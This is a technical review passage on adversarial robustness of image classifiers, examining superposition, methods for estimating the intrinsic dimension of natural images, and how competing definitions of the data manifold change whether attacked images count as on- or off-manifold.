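The data has the same codimension for every network trained on CIFAR-10, so codimension can't explain why robust accuracy ranges from 0% to over 70% among the 18 networks. The geometry that each network learns does vary with robust accuracy, but it may describe robustness more than it explains it.

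In the resolution study, adversarial training outweighed a 39-fold increase in the number of inputs on Food-30 but not on ResynthDB. On Food-30, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 400 pixels withstood about four times the mean squared error that an ordinary one withstood at 64 pixels. On ResynthDB, the adversarially trained network at 400 pixels withstood about 1/32 as much as the ordinary one at 64. All 32 networks on these two datasets tolerated less error per pixel at 400 pixels than at 64.

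The evidence suggests that both influences matter, and which is stronger depends on the task. Codimension's effect is harder to isolate here than in Haldar and colleagues' grey-border experiment, because larger pictures also contain more detail.

Superposition is a rival explanation. It is the overlap that arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which each class has its own inputs and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network has to represent, for example, 30 classes in 10 hidden dimensions, so the directions for the classes overlap.

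Without overlap, the best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ would change only those two classes' inputs, and by the time the network's answer changed, the correct answer would have changed too. With overlap, the attacker can also use the inputs of any unrelated class $i$, in proportion to

$$|w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)|,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that represents class $i$. The network's answer can then change while the correct answer stays the same.

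PGD's changes closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In a linear network, though, the prediction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so PGD should follow it with or without superposition. The transfer results are more informative. As the networks' feature arrangements became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

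Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it, and they present their explanation as a complement to geometric ones. Gorton and Lewis seriously consider that superposition may be the main cause. They found that PGD raised the average number of active features in ResNet-18's last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack barely changed it. One would expect this increase if PGD combines many small overlaps between features, although a strong attack might activate extra features for other reasons.

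Superposition might also explain why the class regions of ordinary networks come so close to noise images. If many unrelated features each add a little to the score for "cat", there are many ways to push a noise image into that class. Researchers could test this by measuring both superposition and participation ratios in networks that differ only in how much their features overlap.

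## How is the manifold of natural images estimated?

Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 range from 7 to 96. The most widely used methods give low figures, even for artificial images built to have a hundred dimensions. Natural images therefore probably vary in more than the 10 to 40 directions researchers usually quote, though in far fewer than there are pixels.

### Four ways to count dimensions

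Local principal component analysis (local PCA) estimates the manifold's intrinsic dimension $k$ near an image. It computes the principal components of the image and its nearest neighbours in the dataset, then counts those with substantial variance. This count equals $k$ if the manifold is nearly flat across the neighbourhood, but curvature spreads the points in extra directions and makes the count too high. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, tested local PCA on a curve that winds through 100-dimensional space, and it estimated 32 dimensions instead of 1.

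Too few neighbours cause the opposite error, because ten points span at most nine dimensions. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) reports that local PCA was off by 891 on a 900-dimensional dataset, which means it returned about 9.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the dimension of the images themselves with the nearest-neighbour likelihood method that Ma and colleagues used on a network's internal activations. The method relies on the number of data points within distance $r$ of a given point growing as $r^k$, where $k$ is the dimension. A ball that holds half as many neighbours therefore has 71% of the radius in two dimensions and 97% in 20. As the dimension rises, the neighbours' distances become nearly equal, so the logarithms of their ratios shrink and the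 estimate, which is the reciprocal of the average logarithm, grows. The paper combines the estimates for different images by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result, so 10 and 30 combine to 15, not 20.

The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) estimates the dimension $k$ from only $r_1$ and $r_2$, the distances to the first and second neighbours. If data are spread evenly around an image, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $t$ is then $t^{-k}$, and the average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$ is $1/k$. A mean log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20, with the second neighbour typically about 5% farther than the first. At higher dimensions the method has to resolve tiny differences, because the mean log ratio is 0.010 for 100 dimensions and 0.0067 for 150.

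The participation ratio, which Salvatore and colleagues used for their class regions, ignores neighbours and works from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix of the whole dataset:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Suppose one eigenvalue is 10, ten are 1 and the rest are zero. The participation ratio is $20^2/110$, or about 3.6, although the data span 11 dimensions. The ratio can also be far too high. The winding curve is one-dimensional, but it varies equally along all 100 axes, so its participation ratio is about 100. The ratio measures how evenly variance is distributed across directions, which may be only weakly related to the dimension of a curved manifold.

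### The published figures

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, 3 to 20 neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Likelihood, 5 neighbours (Haldar and colleagues) | 13 | 28 | – |
| TwoNN (Pope and colleagues) | 15 | 11 | – |
| TwoNN (Haldar and colleagues) | 15 | 32 | – |
| Local PCA (Haldar and colleagues) | 38 | 9 | – |
| GeoMLE, a corrected likelihood method (Pope and colleagues) | 25 | 96 | – |
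| Distances through a neighbour graph (Pope and colleagues) | 7 | 7 | – |
| Participation ratio, single classes (Salvatore and colleagues) | – | about 10 | about 20 |
| Diffusion model, by digit (Stanczuk and colleagues) | 66–152 | – | – |

The methods disagree about which dataset has the lower dimension. Local PCA estimates four times as many dimensions for handwritten digits as for colour photographs. TwoNN gives CIFAR-10 a dimension of 11 in one study and 32 in another, so implementation details matter as much as the choice of method. Pope and colleagues preferred the likelihood method partly because the others gave results they found implausible, such as a TwoNN estimate for MNIST well above the one for CIFAR-100. That is reasonable, but it means their expectations influenced which estimates they preferred.

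The estimate also depends on image size and content. When Pope and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and took two classes at a time, their estimate fell to between 15 and 22. Salvatore and colleagues got a TwoNN estimate of about 45 for scene photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, compared with about 20 for CIFAR-10 classes.

### Why the estimates are probably too low

The best way to check these methods is to run them on images whose dimension is known. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with a network while holding some of its 128 latent variables fixed, so the dimension of the pictures is at most the number of variables left free. They also added noise drawn from a cube of known dimension to CIFAR-10 images, which makes the dimension of the noisy images at least that of the cube. Stanczuk and colleagues generated images of squares and of blurred blobs from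 100 independent numbers.

| Test images | True dimension | Likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated dogs, 16 free numbers | at most 16 | 11–19 |
| Generated dogs, 64 free numbers | at most 64 | 20–32 |
| Generated dogs, 128 free numbers | at most 128 | 20–32 |
| Squares | 100 | 34–38 |
| Blurred blobs | 100 | 35–40 |
| CIFAR-10 with 256-dimensional noise | at least 256 | 20–28 |
| CIFAR-10 with 2,560-dimensional noise | at least 2,560 | 136–197 |

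When the true dimension is about 100, the estimate levels off in the thirties, which is within ImageNet's published range of 26 to 43. The generated dogs are weaker evidence than the squares because the network may not use all its latent variables. Adding at least 256 dimensions of noise to CIFAR-10 produced estimates that would have seemed plausible for the clean photographs.

The shortage of data explains most of this. If 50,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, a point at the centre has its nearest neighbour about 0.58 away, more than halfway to the edge. Halving that distance would take about a million times as many points. The formulas assume that neighbours are close enough for the data to look evenly spread around each image. At these distances, the search extends past the edge of the data and finds fewer points than $r^k$ predicts, so Salvatore and colleagues treat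 a TwoNN estimate as a lower bound unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

Noise raises estimates of intrinsic dimension. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, explain that it disturbs the smallest distances first. At scales below the noise, the data vary in every direction, so an estimate based on the closest neighbours rises towards the ambient dimension. Using more distant neighbours reduces the problem but makes the estimate less local.

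Differences in contrast can also distort estimates of dimension. Huang and colleagues simulated 70-dimensional data whose points differed in overall amplitude, as photographs do. DANCo, one of the most accurate estimators on clean data, estimated 22.8 dimensions before they divided out the amplitudes and 71.9 afterward.

Some datasets have different dimensions at different scales. Pope and colleagues built versions of FONTS, the letter dataset of Stutz and colleagues, with between zero and four kinds of transformation. With none, the dataset is a collection of separate images, so its dimension is strictly zero, but the likelihood estimates were between 1.8 and 3.2. With all four, which Stutz and colleagues describe with six numbers, the estimate was 6.1 from three neighbours and 9.4 from five. The wider neighbourhoods used in the five-neighbour estimate probably include letters from other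 fonts, so differences between fonts count as extra dimensions.

### What a diffusion model knows about directions

By learning to remove noise, a diffusion model in effect learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Split a point near the manifold into its nearest manifold point $x_\parallel$ and its offset $x_\perp$ in the normal directions. For small $\sigma$,

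$$\log p_\sigma(x) \approx \log p_M(x_\parallel) - \frac{\|x_\perp\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $p_M$ is the density along the manifold. The normal part of the score is therefore $-x_\perp/\sigma^2$, which points straight back to the manifold. At an offset of 0.01 with $\sigma = 0.01$, its length is 100. The tangent part depends only on how the density changes along the manifold, and it doesn't grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ratio of the tangent part to the normal part goes to zero with the noise.

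They turn this into an estimate in four steps:

1. Make many slightly noisy copies of one image, four for every input coordinate (3,136 for an MNIST digit).
2. Compute the score at each copy.
3. Stack the scores into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the scores extend in each of $d$ perpendicular directions.
4. Find the largest drop in the sorted singular values. The large values before it belong to normal directions, and the number of small values after it is the estimate of $k$.

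The method of Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 100 and 98 dimensions for the 100-dimensional sets of squares and blobs, respectively. On MNIST, it estimated 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and between 100 and 152 for the other digits, up to ten times the likelihood estimates. For each digit, they report the highest estimate among the images they tried, because errors in their method tend to make it miss tangent directions and so underestimate the dimension.

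As a check, they trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at code lengths of 13 and 38 and levelled off near 152. This supports an estimate well above 13, but the code length at which the error levels off can overstate the dimension. For example, a circle has one dimension, but a continuous code needs two numbers to reproduce all of it.

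Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, get the dimension from the score $s$ at a single point. Their estimator, FLIPD, is

$$\hat{k}(x) = d + \sigma^2\left(\nabla\cdot s(x) + \|s(x)\|^2\right).$$

At a point on the manifold the score is small, and each of the $d-k$ normal directions contributes $-1/\sigma^2$ to the divergence $\nabla\cdot s$, so the right-hand side comes to $k$. Kamkari and colleagues proved this only for flat manifolds. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) extended the proof to more realistic conditions in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*.

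The diffusion approach has produced a believable dimension for digits but not yet for photographs. FLIPD gave average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST when the diffusion model was a simple fully connected network. That network couldn't generate good colour photographs. Convolutional networks could, but with them the automatic choice of noise level stopped giving sensible estimates, even on MNIST. Kamkari and colleagues therefore used FLIPD on CIFAR-10 only to rank images by complexity, and its ranking agreed well with compressed file size.

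Choosing the noise level is difficult for any method of this kind. Kamkari and colleagues give the example of the surface of a thin doughnut. FLIPD estimates that it has two dimensions at low noise and one at high noise, because from far away it looks like a circle. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026) quantify the trade-off in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*. For a manifold of dimension $k$, the error from using noise level $\sigma$ is of order $\sigma^2$, while the squared error from having only $n$ images is of order $1/(n\sigma^k)$. Halving $\sigma$ cuts the first error to a quarter, but in 20 dimensions it multiplies the second by about a million.

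High codimension causes trouble as well. FLIPD adds up contributions from every normal direction, so if a network underestimates each of 3,000 contributions by 1%, the result is off by 30 dimensions. Osada avoids the sum by counting. The negative Jacobian of the score has eigenvalues near 0 along the manifold and near $1/\sigma^2$ perpendicular to it. His method scores each eigenvalue $\lambda$ by

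$$f(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1+(|\lambda|\sigma^2/c)^p}$$

and adds up the scores. With $c = 0.1$ and $p = 4$, a tangent direction counts as 1 and a normal direction as 0.0001, and a 1% error in $\lambda$ makes no real difference to either.

On a curved artificial dataset with 3,072 inputs and pieces of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, Osada's estimates of the dimension were off by 5 on average and FLIPD's by 1,241. On a 900-dimensional dataset, also with 3,072 inputs, the method of Stanczuk and colleagues was off by 2,171, so its estimate was almost the full 3,072. The method's success on their own test images evidently doesn't carry over to every dataset or set-up.

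Counting eigenvalues requires a clear gap between small and large ones. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, note that the Jacobian for real data has a sharp gap but no eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so separating tangent from normal directions requires a cut-off. The choice of cut-off rule is partly subjective. Stanczuk and colleagues place it at the largest drop in the sorted values, whereas *Losing dimensions* (2024) uses a sharp bend and ignores the first value because it tends to be unstable.

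A gap in the singular values is also not necessarily evidence of a manifold. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *TCFG* that scores from the image generator Stable Diffusion have a gap at every noise level, which they take as a sign of a manifold at each level. But their gap comes after the first few singular values. By the rule of Stanczuk and colleagues, there would then be only a handful of normal directions among more than 16,000. The scores seem to come from many different images. If so, the gap describes what those images have in common, not the tangent space at any one of them.

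### Is there a manifold at all?

A low dimension estimate can't confirm the manifold hypothesis, because an estimator returns a number whether or not the data lie on a manifold. The likelihood method estimated fewer than 200 dimensions for the noisy CIFAR-10 images, even though they vary in at least 2,560 directions out of 3,072.

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2016) gives a statistical test for whether data lie near a low-dimensional manifold. The test has to limit the manifold's shape, because a long enough curve could pass through every photograph in a dataset. The user therefore sets a maximum dimension, a maximum volume and a limit on how tightly the manifold may bend or fold back towards itself, as well as a maximum average squared distance from the data to the manifold. From a random sample, the algorithm then decides, with high probability, either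 that a manifold within slightly looser limits fits the data or that no manifold within slightly stricter limits does.

The answer depends on those limits, and nobody knows the right ones for photographs. The number of samples needed is also a problem. According to Pope and colleagues, earlier theory found that it grows exponentially with the manifold's intrinsic dimension but doesn't depend on the ambient dimension. Fefferman and colleagues provide an algorithm with guarantees but draw no conclusion about natural images.

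Brown and colleagues objected to the hypothesis itself in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022). A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but some kinds of image can vary in more ways than others. They proposed that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, and found that dimension estimates for standard image collections differed between classes. The gap between 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9 also suggests that dimension varies by class. Haldar and colleagues' likelihood estimates for individual CIFAR-10 classes differ less, for example 18 for one class and 24 for another.

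Two classes can get different estimates even if their true dimensions are the same, because an estimator's bias also depends on how curved each class is and how densely the dataset samples it. But methods that work one image at a time can at least detect real differences in tests where the true dimensions are known. Stanczuk and colleagues mixed a 10-dimensional sphere with a 30-dimensional one and estimated their dimensions as 10 and 31. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses diffusion-based estimates to sort data into components of different dimension, and finds them more robust to noise than local PCA or the likelihood method.

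### What an estimate can support in a robustness argument

Arguments that need only a high codimension are fairly safe. Even if CIFAR-10 had 300 intrinsic dimensions, about 90% of directions would be normal to the manifold. For MNIST, though, an estimate of 152 intrinsic dimensions gives about four normal directions per tangent direction, while an estimate of 13 gives about 60.

Claims about how steeply an attack leaves the manifold are much less reliable, because they depend on a comparison with random noise, and the share of noise that lies along the manifold is $k/d$. On MNIST, that share is 1.7% if $k$ is 13 and 19% if $k$ is 152. An attack with a tangent share of 10% would therefore have six times the share of noise if $k$ is 13, but only half if $k$ is 152.

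The argument that concentration of measure doesn't force on-manifold mistakes to be close to most photographs, which uses about 20 latent numbers, also depends on the low dimension estimates being roughly right. With 20 latent numbers, the distance from the average code to a half-space containing 1% of the images is more than half a typical code's length. With 150, it would be only 19%.

A biased estimator can still be used to compare datasets if it ranks them correctly. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images of two dog breeds. The classifiers needed more training images to reach the same test error when more latent variables were free to vary. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the number of free latent variables unchanged, made almost no difference. Haldar and colleagues' grey borders also add inputs without adding content, and they made networks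 easier to attack. These experiments suggest that intrinsic dimension affects test error, while extra ambient dimensions mainly affect robustness.

Even an accurate estimate of the manifold's dimension can't establish whether a particular image is on the manifold. A photograph and an attacked copy of it lie in the same 3,072-dimensional space, and most estimators will return a dimension for either one. High density isn't a reliable sign of membership either. Saito and Matsubara point to evidence that the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood are often over-smoothed, while less likely ones can have richer texture.

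Deciding whether an image is on the manifold requires measuring its distance from the manifold. In principle, the score provides this distance. For small noise, $\sigma^2 s(x)$ is approximately the step from $x$ back to the manifold, and the length of this step is the distance. But the score is computed by a neural network trained on images with random noise, so the step is not guaranteed to be right for a perturbation designed to mislead a network.

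## Does the distinction depend on how the manifold is defined?

The distinction depends on how the manifold is defined, sometimes entirely. Suppose an attacker uses PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, to alter a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat. Researchers have used at least six different sets as the data manifold, and the altered photograph belongs to some of them but not to others. Under most of the six, a photograph with harmless random noise would also get the same on-manifold or off-manifold label as the altered one.

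### Six definitions, one altered photograph

The strictest candidate for the manifold is the support of the data distribution, the smallest closed set that contains all the probability. Stutz and colleagues use it to conclude that regular adversarial examples have zero probability, whereas earlier evidence had shown only that their probability was low. In handwritten digits, some background pixels have the same value in every image, so changing one of them takes the image off the support, even if the change comes from a speck of dust on the scanner.

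A looser definition treats the manifold as a high-density region, which contains every image whose probability density exceeds some threshold. Whether the altered dog image counts as on-manifold then depends on the threshold.

A generator's range is the set of images its decoder can produce. For the FONTS letters, this range is exactly the data manifold. But a decoder trained on photographs rarely reproduces any of them perfectly, so even the unaltered dog photograph is usually slightly outside that range.

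For handwritten digits, Stutz and colleagues used a local linear subspace, which is the flat space through an image and its nearest neighbours. The unaltered image therefore always lies on this subspace.

A class region in feature space is the set of internal activations that a network normally produces for one class. When an attack makes the network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, it does so by changing the photograph's activations, which have probably left the region for dogs. Salvatore and colleagues define a related region in pixel space, which contains every image the network confidently assigns to a class.

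The last candidate is the set of images that people would recognise as a dog, and the altered photograph is still in it.

| Definition | Unaltered photograph | With faint random noise | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support of noise-free data | On | Off | Off |
| High-density region | Depends on threshold | Depends on threshold | Depends on threshold |
| Range of a trained generator | Usually slightly off | Off | Off |
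| Local linear subspace | On | Off | Off |
| Dog region in feature space | On | Usually on | Probably off |
| Images people recognise as a dog | On | On | On |

Only the feature-space definition reliably separates the attack from the noise, and it relies on the network under attack to do so. If the network mistook an unaltered image of a dog for a cat, this definition would give the same result as it does for the attacked image. It therefore can't be used to test whether adversarial examples differ from ordinary test errors.

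### Pixel noise fills the space

A digital camera adds a small random error to every colour value. Suppose the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so the support of the image distribution is the whole image space. The codimension is then zero, and off-manifold adversarial examples can't exist, however small $\sigma$ is.

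The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 (one step on the 8-bit brightness scale) moves the image by about 1.52 in L2 distance. The table compares noise of this strength with attack budgets from earlier experiments.

| Images | Length of the noise | Attack budget | Longest L2 change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
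| Squiggles, 60 by 60, grey | 0.24 | L2, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 0.22 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, colour | 1.52 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 6.09 |

The noise is longer than the pixel attack that fooled the Squiggles network on most images, and more than fifty times as long as the change that made Ford and colleagues' network misclassify a panda as an indri. L-infinity attacks at the usual budgets are four to eight times as long as the noise. So a small L2 attack may move a photograph no further from the clean manifold than ordinary camera noise does, while a typical L-infinity attack moves it much further.

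Rounding to 8 bits has a similar effect. It moves each value by up to half a step, which adds up to about 0.44 for a 224 by 224 image. There are also only finitely many 8-bit images, so the support of stored photographs has dimension zero. A smooth manifold can describe photographs only at scales coarser than their noise and rounding.

Noise doesn't make all images equally plausible, though. Take a noisy photograph and add a change $\delta$ of length 0.5, perpendicular to the noise. If we ignore the other clean photographs that might lie behind the result, its density falls by a factor of

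$$e^{\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)} \approx 10^{3500}.$$

Adversarial examples now have extremely low probability instead of zero probability. But a random change of the same length would lower the density just as much as an adversarial one, so density distinguishes attacks from noise no better here than PixelCNN's likelihoods did.

### Widening the manifold or adding robustness

Kindermans and Staats describe their training with noise on Squiggles as widening the manifold until it includes the attacked images. On this account, noisy curves are now the data, so a mistake on one is an ordinary test error.

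Srinivas and colleagues treat noise training as a way to make a network robust, and they keep the manifold of the clean data fixed. A linear model with weights $w$, trained on squared error, shows how this works. If $y$ is the target and $u$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the average loss on noisy copies of an input $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+u)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

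The noise therefore acts as an L2 penalty on the weights. As in two-layer networks, this penalty shrinks the weights in directions the clean data don't use, so the model stops responding to off-manifold changes. For nonlinear networks, training with noise similarly corresponds to a penalty on the gradient.

Both accounts describe the same network and training run, so no measurement on the network could decide between them. They differ only in whether a mistake on a noisy image counts as a test error or as an off-manifold mistake. The sensible choice depends on the images the classifier will be used on. If they come from a noisy camera, it makes sense to count mistakes on noisy images as test errors.

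Adding noise also defines a correct label off the clean manifold, where the clean data define none, and Srinivas and colleagues use noisy data for this reason. In the example of two line segments in a plane, equal noise in all directions leaves the vertical coordinate independent of the class, so the most accurate boundary is the vertical axis, where a competent person would also put it. Without noise, a boundary almost parallel to the segments was just as accurate.

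### Which photographs are on the manifold?

Even without an attacker, it is unclear which real photographs are on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats observe that different lenses distort images differently and that compression leaves traces. A heavily compressed photograph is typical of pictures on the web but doesn't belong in a set of uncompressed ones. Whether "a camera could have produced it" therefore depends on which cameras and file formats are considered. Kindermans and Staats also cite evidence that the distribution shifted when researchers collected a new test set for ImageNet, so even new, unaltered photographs may not come from exactly the same distribution.

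Purpose-built datasets avoid this problem. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) use dSprites, which contains 64 by 64 pixel images of a square, an ellipse and a heart. Each shape varies only in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position, so its images form a four-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space. Sampling these variations on a dense grid allows accurate estimates of the manifold's volume and curvature. Koulakis and Seibold say that only coarse estimates of the geometry are available for real datasets.

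Each class is typically modeled as a separate connected piece. Handwritten digits break that assumption, since the same scrawl can be a 1 or a 7. Where two classes meet, the same direction can also be normal to one class and tangent to the other. Suppose one class lies on a horizontal line and the other on a vertical line that crosses it. At the crossing, a step upwards leaves the first class's manifold but follows the second's, so it stays on the manifold of the data as a whole. Points near the crossing can also be equally close to both lines, so there is no tube around the lines, however thin, in which every point has a unique nearest point on them. Proofs that require such a tube don't apply there.

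Kindermans and Staats also argue that "out of distribution" applies poorly to a single image. A fair coin is as likely to produce a hundred heads in a row as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses. We suspect the coin only because we have chosen to count heads. Similarly, we can test whether a thousand attacked images differ from a thousand clean ones, but to call one image out of distribution we have to choose a feature to judge it by. They therefore ask instead whether an image lies on the data manifold, which has a definite answer for Squiggles but seldom for photographs.

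### Densities that don't fit one thin surface

A more basic objection is that natural images may not lie near a single low-dimensional manifold. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that the manifold hypothesis can't hold for variables that are independent of one another. The paper cites a finding that 3 by 3 pixel patches from natural images concentrate around a two-dimensional manifold. But distant parts of a photograph may vary almost independently, and then their dimensions add up. A greyscale 224 by 224 image contains 5,476 non-overlapping patches of this size. If each varied independently in two dimensions, the manifold of images would have about 11,000 dimensions. Real patches aren't independent, since edges and textures continue from one to the next, so the true figure must be lower. The paper suggests modelling images as a Markov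 random field, in which nearby pixels depend on each other and distant ones can be independent.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated the density directly in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network on greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels to compute an image's log-density at any level of added noise. The training matched how the log-density changes with the image and how it changes with the noise level. Matching the change with noise level keeps the densities consistent across noise levels and lets the researchers normalise them. Two networks trained on non-overlapping sets of 100,000 photographs gave nearly the same density for each image.

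Among 50,000 test photographs, the most likely had about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the density of the least likely. Photographs of small objects on blank backgrounds had high densities and heavily textured ones had low densities, while a plain grey image had a higher density than any of the example photographs. This complicates the high-density definition, because a threshold low enough to include the most textured photographs may also include noisy versions of the plainest ones.

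To measure dimension, Guth and colleagues used how much noise the best possible denoiser leaves behind. Add noise of variance $t$ to an image $x$ to get $y$. If images near $x$ fill a flat $k$-dimensional space, the denoiser can remove the noise perpendicular to that space but can't tell the noise along it from real variation. The squared error that remains is about $tk$, so the effective dimension is

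$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\big\|x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\big\|^2 \,\Big|\, x\Big].$$

For noise variances between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$, they found images whose surroundings had almost every dimension up to the full 4,096. Likely images had low-dimensional surroundings even at small scales, while unlikely ones had nearly full-dimensional surroundings even at fairly large scales.

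Part of this result follows from the method. The network gives every image some density, so the effective dimension has to reach 4,096 once the noise is small enough. Rounding also makes the estimates doubtful below a variance of about $10^{-5}$. The usable range is therefore standard deviations from roughly 1 to 25 brightness steps, which is also the range of most L-infinity budgets. Two networks gave similar estimates, which shows that the estimates are stable, but both networks could share the same error. Guth and colleagues have not proved that their training recovers the true density.

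The method also can't rule out an exact manifold. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that a density spread over the whole space and a density confined to a manifold are different kinds of object, and that comparing their values is meaningless. If clean photographs lay exactly on a manifold, a network of this type would fit the wrong kind of density to them.

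The results do challenge the idea that natural images lie on one manifold with a single low dimension. Natural images are still extremely rare. Guth and colleagues estimate that about $10^{5{,}180}$ of the $10^{9{,}860}$ possible 8-bit images at this size are natural. But the number of available directions varies from image to image, so the share of random noise that lies in tangent directions also varies. It is about 1% for a plain photograph with 50 effective dimensions and about 85% for a textured one with 3,500.

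### Looser uses of the word

Some papers apply "manifold" to sets that have little to do with where the data lie. Srinivas and colleagues explicitly separate the data manifold from a "signal manifold", which keeps only the parts of an image that bear on its label. If the label depends only on the animal and not on the background, changing the grass behind a dog leaves the signal manifold unchanged, even though both photographs are natural. They added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distraction. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was larger for an adversarially trained network. Both kinds of noise move the image off the data manifold, so the experiment measures which parts of an image matter to a network, not how the network responds to leaving the data manifold.

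Liu, Guo and Gao (September 2026) use the word "manifold" even more loosely in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. Their attack is meant to produce adversarial images on one network that also fool others. Before computing each gradient, they apply an operation that is supposed to pull the image towards the manifold. The default operation is resizing, and another option is bit-depth reduction, which rounds the colours to fewer levels. They acknowledge that such operations only approximate the intended effect.

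A projection onto a set leaves everything already in the set unchanged. Resizing and severe bit-depth reduction don't meet this condition, because resizing blurs an unaltered photograph and reducing the bit depth adds bands to a clear sky. Both operations mainly discard detail. Discarding detail does seem to help attacks transfer, since adding the anchoring step to plain PGD raised its average success against 12 other networks from 15.24% to 20.21%. But this doesn't establish that the attacked images were any closer to the data.

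A May 2026 defence moves the manifold inside the network. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, give each class $y$ a small generator $G_y$ that produces feature vectors instead of images. During adversarial training, the attacker can change pixels by up to 8/255 but pays a penalty for moving the features $\phi(x)$ away from the generator's range:

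$$\min_z \|\phi(x) - G_y(z)\|^2.$$

This measure gives a distance rather than a yes-or-no answer, but it is doubtful that the set it uses represents the manifold well. Xian and colleagues train each generator to minimise the average squared distance between its output for a random code and the features of a random image from the class. Since the code and the image are unrelated, the generator does best by ignoring the code and always outputting the class's average features. Taken literally, this makes the "manifold" a single point. Even with a better generator, static that happened to produce typical dog features would count as being on the dog manifold.

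### Measuring degree instead of membership

The natural reply to these objections is to measure how far an image has moved instead of asking whether it is on the manifold. Distance, density and tangent share can all measure this, but each needs a reference point. An L2 distance of 1.5 corresponds to one brightness step of noise for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, but to about seven steps for a CIFAR-10 image. Density varies so much between photographs that an image's density should be compared with that of the same image under random noise of equal length. Random noise is also the baseline for tangent share.

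Srinivas and colleagues already use a graded measure, a ratio that compares a network's response to off-manifold noise with its response to all noise. A network equally sensitive in every direction would score $1 - k/d$, or about 0.99 for CIFAR-10 with an intrinsic dimension of 20. A score of 0.5 would therefore mean that the network is much less sensitive per direction off the manifold than along it.

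An alternative is to put a probability measure on the starting images only. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, defines an image's escape energy $\phi(x)$ as the smallest permitted change that takes it to the decision boundary. The share of the data that an attacker with budget $\delta$ could move that far is

$$\mu\big(\{x : \phi(x) \le \delta\}\big),$$

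where $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting images. The researcher chooses separately how to measure a change and which paths are permitted. Allowing only paths along the manifold gives on-manifold vulnerability, and allowing every path gives vulnerability to regular attacks. Huang also separates the existence of such a path from an attack's ability to find it. This share makes sense even when nobody can say whether the final image is natural. The full theory still assumes a smooth, compact, low-dimensional manifold, though, so it doesn't answer the objection from Guth and colleagues.

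Several earlier claims still hold if being on the manifold is a matter of degree. In the Squiggles comparison, the clean curves and their labels are known exactly, so it remains true that mistakes close to the clean curves are rarer and more excusable than mistakes reached by changing pixels freely. The distances that Stutz and colleagues measured on FONTS are also still valid, although they still need a comparison with random noise.

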